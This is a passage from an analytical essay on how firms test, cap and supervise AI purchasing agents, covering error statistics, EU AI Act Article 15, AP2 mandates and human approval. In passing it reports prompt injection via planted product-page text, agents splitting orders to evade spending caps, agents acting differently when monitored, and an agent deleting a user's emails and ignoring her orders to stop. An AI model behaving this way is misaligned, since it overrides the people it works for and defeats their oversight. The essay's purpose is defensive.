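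Errors also differ widely in cost. Suppose that of the firm's 50 wrong orders in a month, 40 are boxes it can return for $15 each, nine are $400 boxes it can't return, and one is a wrong part that stops a production line and costs $20,000. The errors cost $24,200 in total, and the wrong part accounts for 83% of that. A second agent with twice the error rate would make 100 errors, but if all of them were boxes the firm could return for $15, they would cost $1,500, about a sixteenth as much.

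The simplest way to allow for some errors costing more than others is to multiply the expected number of each type of error by its average cost and set a ceiling on the sum. But an agent can stay under that ceiling and still make a rare but disastrous error, so it makes sense to add a separate, much lower limit for severe errors.

### Choosing the test cases

Past orders are the best source of realistic cases, since the firm already knows the right answers. The test should run the whole agent, with its real instructions, tools and supplier websites, because the model is not the only part that can fail. It should also include difficulties that come up in real work, such as vague requests, discontinued products and two printers with similar names.

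The firm then needs test cases in which something deliberately goes wrong. A tester can hide an instruction in a product page, cut off the price feed, or block a supplier's acceptance message to see whether the agent orders twice. Another tester can play a salesperson who asks for the budget. Zhu and colleagues found that many buyers' agents revealed their budgets, and some then paid more than the retail price. The agent's provider may also bias its recommendations. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

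The firm should score manipulated cases separately from ordinary ones. It can plan around a steady rate of ordinary misreadings, but a dishonest seller will repeat whatever trick works. If 3 of 500 test cases fail because a planted sentence makes the agent buy a service plan, the average failure rate is 0.6%, but a seller who finds that sentence may succeed nearly every time.

### Why one success proves little

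Demonstrations usually show an agent completing a task once. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each task and the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing eight in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within an order. A toner order might involve eight steps, from finding the right printers to confirming the delivery date, and an agent that performs each step correctly 95% of the time would get about a third of its orders wrong. To get 99.5% of orders right, it would need to perform each step correctly about 99.94% of the time.

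Even at 99.5%, the firm would get through fewer than one day in five without a bad order, because it places about 333 orders a day and 0.995³³³ is about 0.19.

An agent with an average success rate of 95% may fail independently on each run, whatever the instruction, or it may always fail the same 5% of instructions and get the rest right every time. If it always fails the same instructions, the firm can find them and give them to a person. There is no such easy fix for unpredictable failures. Running each test case several times shows which kind of agent the firm has.

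### How many trials

Suppose the firm decides that its agent may get fewer than 0.5% of orders wrong. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm wants n large enough that an agent at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.005 this gives 597.6, so the firm needs 598 error-free trials to support an error rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 error-free trials. For small limits, dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer.

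However, a test that requires no mistakes in 598 trials will often fail an agent that is good enough. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the maximum the firm allows, would fail 45% of the time. The firm can allow one mistake if it runs more trials, and with 947 trials the same agent would fail 24% of the time.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
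|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The firm has to choose the row and column before it starts testing. If it runs 598 trials, sees an error and then decides to continue to 947, it has given the agent two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It also can't fix the fault and rerun the same cases, because the repair may work only on those cases.

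Liang and Xu's 720 negotiations produced no losses. Even with the three flagships pooled, the formula supports only the conclusion that the loss rate is below 0.42%, which would still allow about 40 bad orders in a month of 10,000.

Rare and severe errors are harder to test for. To support a rate below one in 10,000, the firm would need 29,956 clean trials on ordinary orders. It would need fewer if it knew which orders could go severely wrong. Suppose only 100 of its 10,000 monthly orders are for parts that could stop the production line. One severe error a month would then be 1% of those orders, and 299 clean trials on critical parts alone would support a rate below 1%. This works only if severe errors are confined to the orders the firm has identified. Otherwise, it is cheaper to make the ordering tool block any order that could be a severe error unless a person approves it.

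### When errors come together or conditions change

The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the orders the agent will handle. Test sets often break this assumption. A tester may reach 600 trials by taking 100 purchasing situations and wording each one six ways. If the agent can't identify which cartridge fits a printer, it will probably get all six versions wrong, so the firm learns little more from the six trials than it would from one.

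Survey statisticians correct for similarity within groups by estimating an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 600 trials count as about 171 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports only a failure rate below roughly 1.7%. If ρ is 1, they count as 100, and the limit rises to about 3%.

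Faults that depend on time are even harder to catch in testing. The firm described earlier has a 0.5% error rate that comes entirely from one 43-hour failure of its price feed each year. If it runs all its trials in one afternoon, the feed will almost certainly be working and the agent will pass every trial. Spreading the trials over several weeks helps a little, but deliberately cutting the feed is much more informative.

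A second AI agent that checks the first one's work may make the same mistakes. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic added an AI "CEO" to stop its AI shopkeeper giving money away, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

Conditions can also change after the test. The second Vend system had been making money in Anthropic's offices before the reporters got access to it. The three loss-making contracts between flagships in Liang and Xu's study may be another example. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three. It made no such contracts in 240 negotiations against itself, but made three in the 480 where it sold to other vendors' models, a rate of about 0.6%. The new opponents may have caused the errors, or the first test may have been too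 small to show them. Even at a constant rate of 0.6%, 240 negotiations would produce no loss-making contracts more than one time in five.

### Testing again

A firm should test its agent again after a model update, because the old results describe software it no longer uses. It should also retest when the agent's instructions or tools change, when the agent starts handling a new category of goods, or when a supplier replaces human salespeople with an AI agent. Some providers update models without much notice, so a firm should try to get its provider to promise notice or let it stay on a fixed version until it has finished testing.

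The second test can take less work than the first. The firm can run the old and new versions on the same cases and have staff review only the orders on which the versions differ. If they disagree on 12 of 598 orders, staff have to read only those 12. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the test also needs some new cases with known answers. The firm can then give the new version a small share of real orders, perhaps only returnable ones, before giving it the rest.

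Between updates, the firm can use live orders to check whether the agent's performance has changed. If the error rate holds at 0.5% and errors are isolated, the firm should find between 36 and 64 bad orders in most months. A month with 90 would be a strong sign that something had changed, and would justify suspending the agent until someone found the cause. To catch errors that nobody complains about, the firm needs to check a random sample of orders as well as the returns.

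### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to put performance requirements into law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Providers may use measures such as backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. An ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, in which case these duties wouldn't apply to it. The duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

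Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these measures suit AI agents badly. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and many tasks people give to agents don't have one. The Act doesn't define consistency, and in practice evaluators measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same weaknesses as those measures. They think robustness suits agents best because it concerns behaviour under changing conditions. But the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults and largely leaves out cases where an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended.

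The objection to accuracy as a measure is weaker for an agent that makes purchases than for one that allocates scarce housing assistance, because someone can check whether a cartridge fits the printer. The objection applies again when the agent negotiates, because nobody knows the lowest price the supplier would have taken.

Article 15 leaves out most of what a firm would want to know about an agent that makes contracts. It sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require providers to weight errors by cost or report how many trials they ran. A provider that saw one error in 200 trials could declare an accuracy of 99.5%, though the result is compatible with a true error rate of 2.35%. The declared figure also wouldn't show whether errors were isolated or all happened on the same day. It describes the agent in the provider's set-up, but performance depends heavily on the tools and permissions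 the deployer chooses. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that deployers' only relevant duties under the Act are to monitor the system and keep logs.

### Should the law require a high level of performance?

A legislator could go further than article 15 and forbid agents from making contracts until they reach a stated level of reliability. The case for such a rule is fairly weak for a firm's own purchasing agent, because the firm pays for most of the agent's wrong orders and so already has a reason to test it. The firm also knows better than a regulator which errors would hurt it.

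A consumer whose agent makes 30 purchases a year, by contrast, would need about 20 years to collect 598 trials, while the provider can run them in a day. The Project Deal results suggest that the consumer wouldn't notice a mediocre agent in the meantime. Competition between providers won't improve reliability much if customers can't observe it. This is a standard argument for minimum requirements in other consumer products.

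Some harm also falls on people outside the contract. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' mistaken purchases need not distort market prices if each consumer has little effect on prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If millions of shoppers use agents with the same bias towards one marketplace, prices there will stop reflecting what people want. No single shopper or firm has much reason to pay to prevent this. A limit on each agent's error rate wouldn't prevent it, because every agent could meet the limit and still err in the same direction, so a regulator would have to test for the bias itself.

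The main objection is cost. The number of trials depends on the target error rate, not the size of the business. Suppose each trial costs $5, mostly for someone to check the result. Then 598 trials cost $2,990, which is trivial for a firm that spends $4 million a month. A shop that places 100 orders a month at $400 each would expect one bad order every two months, or an average of $200 a month, so the test would cost as much as 15 months of errors. New providers would face a similar burden, and established ones might welcome a rule that kept competitors out. Letting a provider test the agent once for all its customers would help, with each deployer testing only what it has changed. But the tests would then be somewhat less realistic, and so less useful.

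Providers would also tune their agents to the test. If the cases are public, a model can learn them without getting better at buying toner. An agent can also improve its score by refusing every difficult instruction. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected to be monitored and behaved differently otherwise. An independent tester could keep the cases secret, change them often, and compare the scores with errors in live orders, though this adds to the cost.

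Human performance is the obvious benchmark for the level an agent must reach. If purchasing staff get 1% of orders wrong, banning an agent that gets 0.5% wrong would mean more bad contracts. Cheong and colleagues observe that the legal duty of care requires an agent to show the competence expected of others in similar circumstances, and that no such professional baseline exists for AI agents. A firm could create a rough baseline by giving its own staff the same test cases as the agent.

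Matching people's average error rate isn't enough if the agent's errors are of a different kind. A purchasing officer who misreads a catalogue is unlikely to do it 600 times in two days, and would probably query a $100,000 box of toner. The requirement should be stricter than the human rate for errors that are severe or likely to come in bulk, but it could be looser for cheap, returnable goods. If each return costs $15, an agent that gets 1% of such orders wrong costs the firm an average of 15 cents an order, while three minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs $1.50. A rule requiring human accuracy could prevent that saving even if the firm was happy to pay for the returns.

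These differences make a single legal threshold hard to defend. A more modest rule would require providers that sell agents to consumers to publish their test results in a common form, and would set minimum standards only for severe errors and for resistance to known kinds of manipulation. Shoppers and magazines that compare products would find "no errors in 2,995 ordinary purchases and four in 500 with a dishonest seller" much more useful than an accuracy figure of 99.5%.

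## Limiting what the agent may agree to

An agent that passes its tests will still place some bad orders. The firm can limit the damage by deciding in advance which goods, suppliers, amounts, dates and terms the agent may accept, and having ordinary software reject everything else. These limits work well against very large or strange orders, but are much less effective against wrong orders that look normal.

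### Turning an intention into limits

An experienced employee knows what to do with an instruction such as "keep the offices stocked with toner at a sensible price", but a program can't check an order against it. The firm has to translate it into conditions that software can test using the data in the order. For toner, these might be:

- any of the 12 cartridges that fit the firm's printers, and no more than four of each per order;
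- only the three suppliers the firm has approved;
- at most $5,000 per order and, across everything the agent buys, $160,000 per day;
- no orders after December 31 unless someone renews the agent's authority;
- no automatic renewals, service plans or goods the firm can't return.

The list of permitted goods probably prevents more everyday errors than the other limits. It would have blocked the $400 order for cartridges that fit none of the firm's printers. But when the firm buys a new kind of printer, the agent can't order cartridges for it until someone updates the list. A firm that buys thousands of products may have to permit whole categories instead, which lets more mistakes through.

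Terms are the hardest to check. Prices and quantities are numbers, but an automatic renewal may be in the ninth paragraph of a supplier's conditions. If the firm uses a language model to look for it, the limit is only as reliable as the model. A simpler method is to let the agent accept only conditions that the firm's lawyers have already approved. The software compares the supplier's text with the approved copy and stops the order if anything has changed.

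Limits can also depend on circumstances. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out rules that access-control software could apply to AI agents. These rules can restrict authority to a certain region, require several people to grant it together, or limit how many times an agent can pass it on. With an expiry date, nobody has to remember to cancel the authority. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user signs a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

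### What the caps stop

The firm's orders average $400, so a $5,000 cap allows most legitimate purchases. It blocks an order for 100 boxes of toner, which would cost $40,000, and the single box listed at $100,000 in the faulty price list. If the agent orders 12 boxes when the office wanted one, the total is $4,800, which is under the cap, but the limit of four per order blocks it.

A cap on single orders is also easy to get around. If the software rejects a $40,000 order, the model may split it into eight orders of $5,000 to complete its task. The daily cap limits how much it can spend this way.

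The firm spends about $133,333 on an average day, so a cap of $160,000 is 20% above the average. Suppose the standard deviation of its order values is $400. The standard deviation of a day's total is then $400 × √333, or about $7,300, which puts the cap about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. Daily spending would almost never reach the cap through ordinary variation, though someone might have to raise it before a busy season.

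Without a daily cap, a fault that pushed every order up to $5,000 would commit the firm to about $1.67 million in a day, and an agent stuck in a loop could spend more. The cap limits this to $160,000 a day. The software has to count each order toward the cap when the agent places it, since the invoice may arrive weeks later. The total loss still depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. If staff review purchases once a week, the agent could commit the firm to $1.12 million before they look.

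Neither cap stops the 50 wrong $400 orders a month, because they average less than two orders and about $667 a day. The caps would also miss the 43-hour failure of the price feed, because the firm normally buys 600 orders worth $240,000 in that time. A limit on price changes might catch the failure, for example by rejecting any price more than 20% above the last invoice. The comparison has to use the firm's own invoices, because a check that relies on the broken feed will fail along with it.

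### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it in the agent's instructions, for example "Never spend more than $5,000 on one order." The model usually follows it, but even OpenAI's o3 sometimes overspent in the negotiation tests, even though its budget was in the prompt. A dishonest seller can also plant a sentence claiming that the limit doesn't apply to its product.

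Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. All the checks AP2 requires must run in deterministic code.

For the firm, this means putting the check in the ordering tool. If the model requests $6,000 of paper, the tool compares that amount with the cap and rejects the request, whatever reasoning led the model to make it. This works only if the model has no other way to spend money, such as a card number it can type into a web page, and can't edit the file that contains the limits.

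*Overlaying Governance* notes that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain its access to resources. For a purchasing agent, the main resource is money. A payment card with a low limit works even for agents such as Meta's Muse that buy through a store's ordinary pages, where the shopper has no ordering tool between the model and the checkout. But the limit applies only to the amount and perhaps the shop, so it doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong cartridge.

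Telling the model about most limits still helps, because it will then waste less time on orders that the software will reject. The maximum price in a negotiation may be an exception, because an agent can't reveal to the seller a number it was never given.

Agents that create other agents need further limits. Under the common law, a human agent generally can't hand their authority to someone else without the principal's permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the reason for this rule may apply more strongly to software, which can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them. It proposes giving each sub-agent a credential derived from its creator's, with no wider permissions. The sub-agents also need to share one budget, because ten sub-agents that each had a $160,000 daily cap could together spend $1.6 million a day.

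### Hacker and Holweg's proposal

A limit in the firm's own software can stop an order, but if an order gets through, the firm usually can't cancel it on the basis of the limit, because the supplier never knew the limit existed. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes European rules that would give some limits legal force against the counterparty. The rules might apply only to parties that choose them.

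Like the UN's Model Law, their rules would make contracts valid without human review and would normally bind the principal to them. The rules would make exceptions if the counterparty acted in bad faith or the agent had evidently exceeded its authority.

Hacker and Holweg then suggest a statutory list of contracts that no AI agent could make, or could make only with stronger safeguards. It could cover:

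- disposals of a company's core assets;
- acts that change the structure of a company, which would presumably include a merger;
- commitments above a standard value, such as €1 million, depending on the sector.

German law already limits human agents in this way, and even one with general authority to act for a business can't sell the whole enterprise or its real estate. Because such a limit is in a statute, a counterparty can't easily claim it didn't know about it. The list is meant to prevent catastrophes caused by system errors or by manipulation such as prompt injection. It wouldn't cover the firm's $400 orders, and a faulty agent could still commit the firm to $1 million through 200 orders of $5,000 each.

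For everything not on the list, they propose what they call an "authority traffic light". By default, a principal's internal limits wouldn't affect a counterparty unless it knew or should have known about them. Principals could make their limits known by choosing a standard grade of authority in advance. A colour would show the grade to people, and a machine-readable certificate would show it to the counterparty's software.

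Despite the name, Hacker and Holweg don't define three levels or say what each colour would permit. For the purchasing firm, green could let the agent buy approved goods for up to $5,000, amber could let it negotiate larger orders that a person must confirm, and red could cover contracts it can't make at all. The certificate could carry more detail than a colour. Europe may already have a place to store that detail, since Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* explains that the EU's digital identity wallet can hold statements of an agent's spending caps, permitted actions and period of authority.

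The main objection is that none of this needs new law. In *Autonomous systems*, Zhai (2026) concludes that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of the contracts they form and their unexpected outputs. Zhai wasn't responding to Hacker and Holweg, but their paper contains a partial reply. The law on mistakes differs between EU countries, which matters more when principals can't fully predict what their agents will do. Agency law also has few clear prohibitions, and because it protects outsiders who rely on appearances, it can hold a principal to a contract that exceeds the principal's internal limits.

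Zhai has the better argument on the basic validity of these contracts, which courts and older statutes already accept. The traffic light may not need much legislation either. If a supplier's software receives a certificate that caps the agent's orders at $5,000, a court could decide under ordinary principles that the supplier should have known about the cap. Getting everyone to use the same format is the difficult part. The list of forbidden contracts has a stronger case for legislation, because a firm can't tell everyone that its agent may not sell its factory.

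The proposal also poses a risk to consumers. Hacker and Holweg illustrate the traffic light with the *Air Canada* case. The airline could have labelled its chatbot as able to give information and sell ordinary tickets, but not to grant rebates. Anything the chatbot said about rebates would then have been void. Jake Moffatt might have lost, although his claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't depend on the chatbot's power to make contracts. It is less reasonable to expect a grieving traveller to know what an amber light on a chat window means than to expect a supplier's software to read a certificate. The proposal does call for prominent disclosure, but it would be fairer if the airline also had to stop the chatbot from promising what it couldn't grant.

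### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Audrey Duet describes the World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record in which an organisation sets out what an agent may do, in which contexts and under what conditions, and who oversees it. Each profile applies to a particular deployment, so the same software could have a strict profile for buying machine parts and a looser one for stationery. If several agents work together, one profile covers them all. The organisation can widen an agent's authority as the agent proves reliable, or reduce it after problems.

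Duet illustrates the need for such limits with two businesses that the start-up Andon Labs handed over to AI agents. Mona, which ran a café in Stockholm, ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. Luna, which ran a shop in San Francisco, struggled to set prices that matched demand. Duet attributes these problems to unclear boundaries and weak oversight as well as technical failure. This explanation is convincing for the café, because software could have rejected any ingredient that wasn't needed for the menu, but less so for the shop. A minimum price would prevent sales at a loss, but an agent can't work out from any limit what customers will pay.

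A firm's own staff and engineers use the profile to see what the agent may do, but it has no legal effect on suppliers, who may never see it. With the traffic light, Hacker and Holweg want the counterparty to see the limits and face consequences for ignoring them. A firm could use the same limits for both, but neither the profile nor the coloured label stops an order unless somebody turns it into code.

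### A signed mandate, step by step

A mandate is a record of what the principal has authorised the agent to do. A digital signature lets others check who approved it and whether anyone has altered it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. If the shopper will be absent, both begin as "open" mandates, which contain limits but no particular purchase. AP2 previously called its main records intent and cart mandates, and older descriptions still use those names.

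In one of AP2's examples, a shopper wants one pair of gold sneakers from a particular shop for no more than $200. The purchase works as follows when the shopper is absent:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the product, quantity and shop, and an open payment mandate with the price limit. Both name a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so that nobody else can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the limits to the shopper. The shopper approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. The shopper can then leave.
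3. The agent finds the sneakers and fills a cart. The shop signs a record of the cart, including the price of $199.
4. The agent's software signs two "closed" mandates for this exact cart and amount. They include a code calculated from the shop's record, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, the shop and the amount, and then issues a payment token for this purchase.
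6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the cart is the one it signed and that the items are within the shopper's limits. Its payment processor checks the payment mandates before handling the payment.
7. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the shopper is present, open mandates are unnecessary. The shopper sees the finished cart and approves it on the trusted surface, which signs the closed mandates directly.

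The shop can verify that the shopper approved these sneakers without learning that the shopper would have paid $200, because the price limit is in the payment mandate. A shop that processes its own payments would probably see the limit. The bank that issued the card may also receive the mandate, but AP2 doesn't guarantee this. EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, is developing a framework to address this gap and has released a draft for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let participants in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised.

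A shop that doesn't recognise one of the limits, or can't tell whether the cart obeys it, has to treat the check as failed. It can then ask for the shopper to come back and approve the cart. This is safe, but few shops may be able to complete a purchase for a shopper with unusual limits. The protocol's predefined limits cover merchants, products, quantities, amounts, dates and the like. None covers returns or automatic renewals, though developers can add new kinds of limit.

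AP2 also guards against duplicate orders. After signing a purchase, the agent's software must not sign another under the same open mandate unless it receives a receipt rejecting the first, so a lost acceptance should no longer lead to a second order. However, this safeguard depends mainly on the agent's software, because credential providers may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

The agent drafts the mandate, so a misunderstanding can end up in the signed limits. If a traveller wants to go to Paris, Texas, but the agent drafts a mandate for Paris, France, the trusted surface will show a trip to France. If the traveller approves it without reading carefully, the signature will still be valid. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after asking the shopper. The merchant then has only the provider's word that the shopper agreed, and the provider would have a stake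 in any dispute about the agent's mistake.

The protocol suits one shopper's errand better than the firm's 333 orders a day. Its budget limit applies to the total spent under one mandate, with no daily cap, so the firm would need a new mandate with a $160,000 budget every morning. The list of products also has to match a single checkout, so it can't cover purchases spread over many orders. For now, the firm would do better to keep its daily cap in its own ordering tool and use mandates to show suppliers what they may rely on.

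A signed mandate could help the firm in a dispute under article 8 of the Model Law. If the mandate capped orders at $5,000 and the supplier accepted one for $40,000, the supplier would struggle to deny that it had reason to know the firm didn't expect the order. But the mandate would also make it harder for the firm to get out of a mistaken order for $4,800, because the firm had signed a statement that it would accept orders of that size.

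### The FIDO Alliance's work

Companies will gain little from signed mandates if every payment firm uses a different format. By May 2026, Google had donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys for passwordless login. According to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, two working groups are developing standards from it. CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on authenticating agents, and Mastercard and Visa chair the one on payments.

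The groups are also drawing on Mastercard's draft framework, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, which does a similar job. It defines a chain of signed credentials as evidence that an agent stayed within the authority a person gave it. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that the framework is also aimed at business procurement, which is closer to what the purchasing firm needs.

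Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that each agent needs an identity others can verify, each transaction needs limits set by a person, and that person must be able to withdraw the authority at any time. In September 2026 he still described much of this as work to be done. AP2 is weakest on withdrawal. It recommends short expiry times and calls for the agent's software to let users manage their mandates, but its checks for merchants don't cover whether the user has since withdrawn a mandate.

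### When an authorised purchase is still a bad one

A purchase can pass every check in AP2 and still be a mistake. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who founded an AI company, writes that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to make judgments. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

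Suppose the firm's signed mandate for office supplies allows any of the 12 approved cartridges, and the agent orders black when the office has run out of cyan. The order is below both caps, the supplier is approved, and all the signatures are valid. The supplier can prove that the firm authorised the purchase, but the mandate doesn't show that the office needed a different colour. AP2 acknowledges that an agent may choose badly, particularly after prompt injection, and relies on the limits to restrict the harm.

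Wagman proposes that mandates also record the user's priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software can enforce that condition if the seller marks its fares clearly, and can check that the flights are on the right dates. But a family that would accept a longer trip to the beach for a much better hotel can't easily express that as a rule, and a merchant's software couldn't verify that the agent had weighed it properly. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, avoids this problem for now by requiring the user to approve every purchase.

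## Human approval and supervision

Limits let through any order that looks normal, such as black cartridges for an office that has run out of cyan, but someone who knows the office might notice the mistake. Human approval means that a person confirms a particular order before it takes effect. Supervision is broader and includes watching the agent while it works and checking its orders afterwards. Both take staff time, and experiments from 2026 suggest that tired or badly informed reviewers can miss most of the errors in what they review.

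### Four ways to involve a person

A firm can have someone approve every order, approve only orders above a threshold, watch the agent in real time with the power to stop it, or review orders after the agent places them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these roles. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who monitors and steps in on exceptions is "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews overall results is "over the loop".

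Having a person approve every order can catch any error that is visible in the order, whatever its size. Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to find out what the office asked for and whether the product fits. At $30 an hour, each check costs $6. The firm in the running example would pay $60,000 a month to check its 10,000 orders and would need more than eight people working eight hours a day. If the reviewers caught 60% of the 50 bad orders, they would stop 30, worth $12,000. A shopper whose agent makes 30 purchases a year would spend only six hours a year on the same checks.

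With a threshold, reviewers see only the orders where a mistake would be expensive. If 100 of the firm's orders each month are above $2,000, checking them costs $600. But reviewers would miss wrong $400 orders, which are most of the firm's errors.

Live supervision works best against correlated errors. In the firm's 43-hour price-feed failure, a supervisor who stopped the agent after two hours would limit the damage to about $11,000 (28 orders) instead of $240,000. But paying someone $30 an hour to watch around the clock would cost about $263,000 a year, which is more than the $229,000 saved. An alarm that calls an employee when prices jump would be much cheaper and nearly as effective.

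The supervisor also needs to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Reviewing orders after they are placed doesn't delay them, and it catches errors that only become obvious on delivery. It can also be cheap, because the firm can check a sample. Checking 300 orders a month would cost $1,800, but the sample would contain only one or two of the 50 errors, so sampling is more useful for measuring the error rate than for reducing it. A correlated fault continues until the next review. A daily review would limit it to about 333 orders, worth $133,000, compared with $933,000 for a weekly review. The contracts already exist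 by then, so the firm saves money on those orders only if it can cancel them or return the goods.

### When approval pays

Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, d the share of wrong orders that the reviewer catches, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss on an order is pL. With one, the reviewer still misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected cost is p(1 − d)L + c. Approval pays when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

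p × d × L > c

Suppose 0.5% of contracts contain an error (p), reviewers catch 60% of errors (d), and each review costs $6 (c). Human approval then saves money when the loss from an error (L) is more than 6 / (0.005 × 0.6), or $2,000. If tired reviewers catch only 30% of errors, L has to be more than $4,000.

L is the loss from the mistake, which can be very different from the price. A $6 check isn't worth making on a $4,000 order that the firm can return for $15, but it is worth making on a cheap part that could stop the production line. In the earlier example, the firm places 100 orders a month for critical parts and one of them goes wrong, at a cost of $20,000. Each check on those orders is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $120. The firm should therefore choose which orders need approval mainly by what the goods are for and whether it can return them. When thinking about permissions, the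 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly cared about whether they could undo an action, as well as whether it matched what they wanted.

The chance of error also varies between orders. Suppose the firm's software flags orders with a new supplier, an unusual quantity or a large price change. It flags 200 orders a month, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. The chance of error among flagged orders is 15%, so approval saves money whenever L is more than about $67. Checking all 200 costs $1,200 and stops 18 bad orders, worth $7,200 at the average price. Checking the other 9,800 would cost another $58,800 and stop 12 more.

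The rule leaves out the cost of refusing good orders by mistake. If reviewers refuse 5% of good orders and each refusal costs $20 in delay and repeated work, the average cost of a review rises by about $1, and the smallest loss worth checking for rises from $2,000 to about $2,330.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The weakest number in the calculation is d. Psychologists have long studied automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. A purchasing reviewer could approve the wrong cartridge because the agent chose it or because no alert appeared.

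The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable view of AI, or if the correction took extra effort. Approval screens often discourage correction in the same way, because approving an order takes one click, while refusing it may mean explaining what is wrong or placing the order by hand.

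*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did their usual kind of work. A purchasing officer who knows the firm's printers may therefore catch more errors than the participants in the experiments below.

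The largest recent test of human approval is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it traditionally asks the user to approve risky commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

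Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it was replacing approval with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would not have harmed them. Still, the drop over the session is a concern for a firm whose agent places 333 orders a day.

Yan had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's tasks required. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent an average of about eight seconds on each request. About a third of them approved $12 of travel insurance that the task didn't call for, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have wanted these things, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

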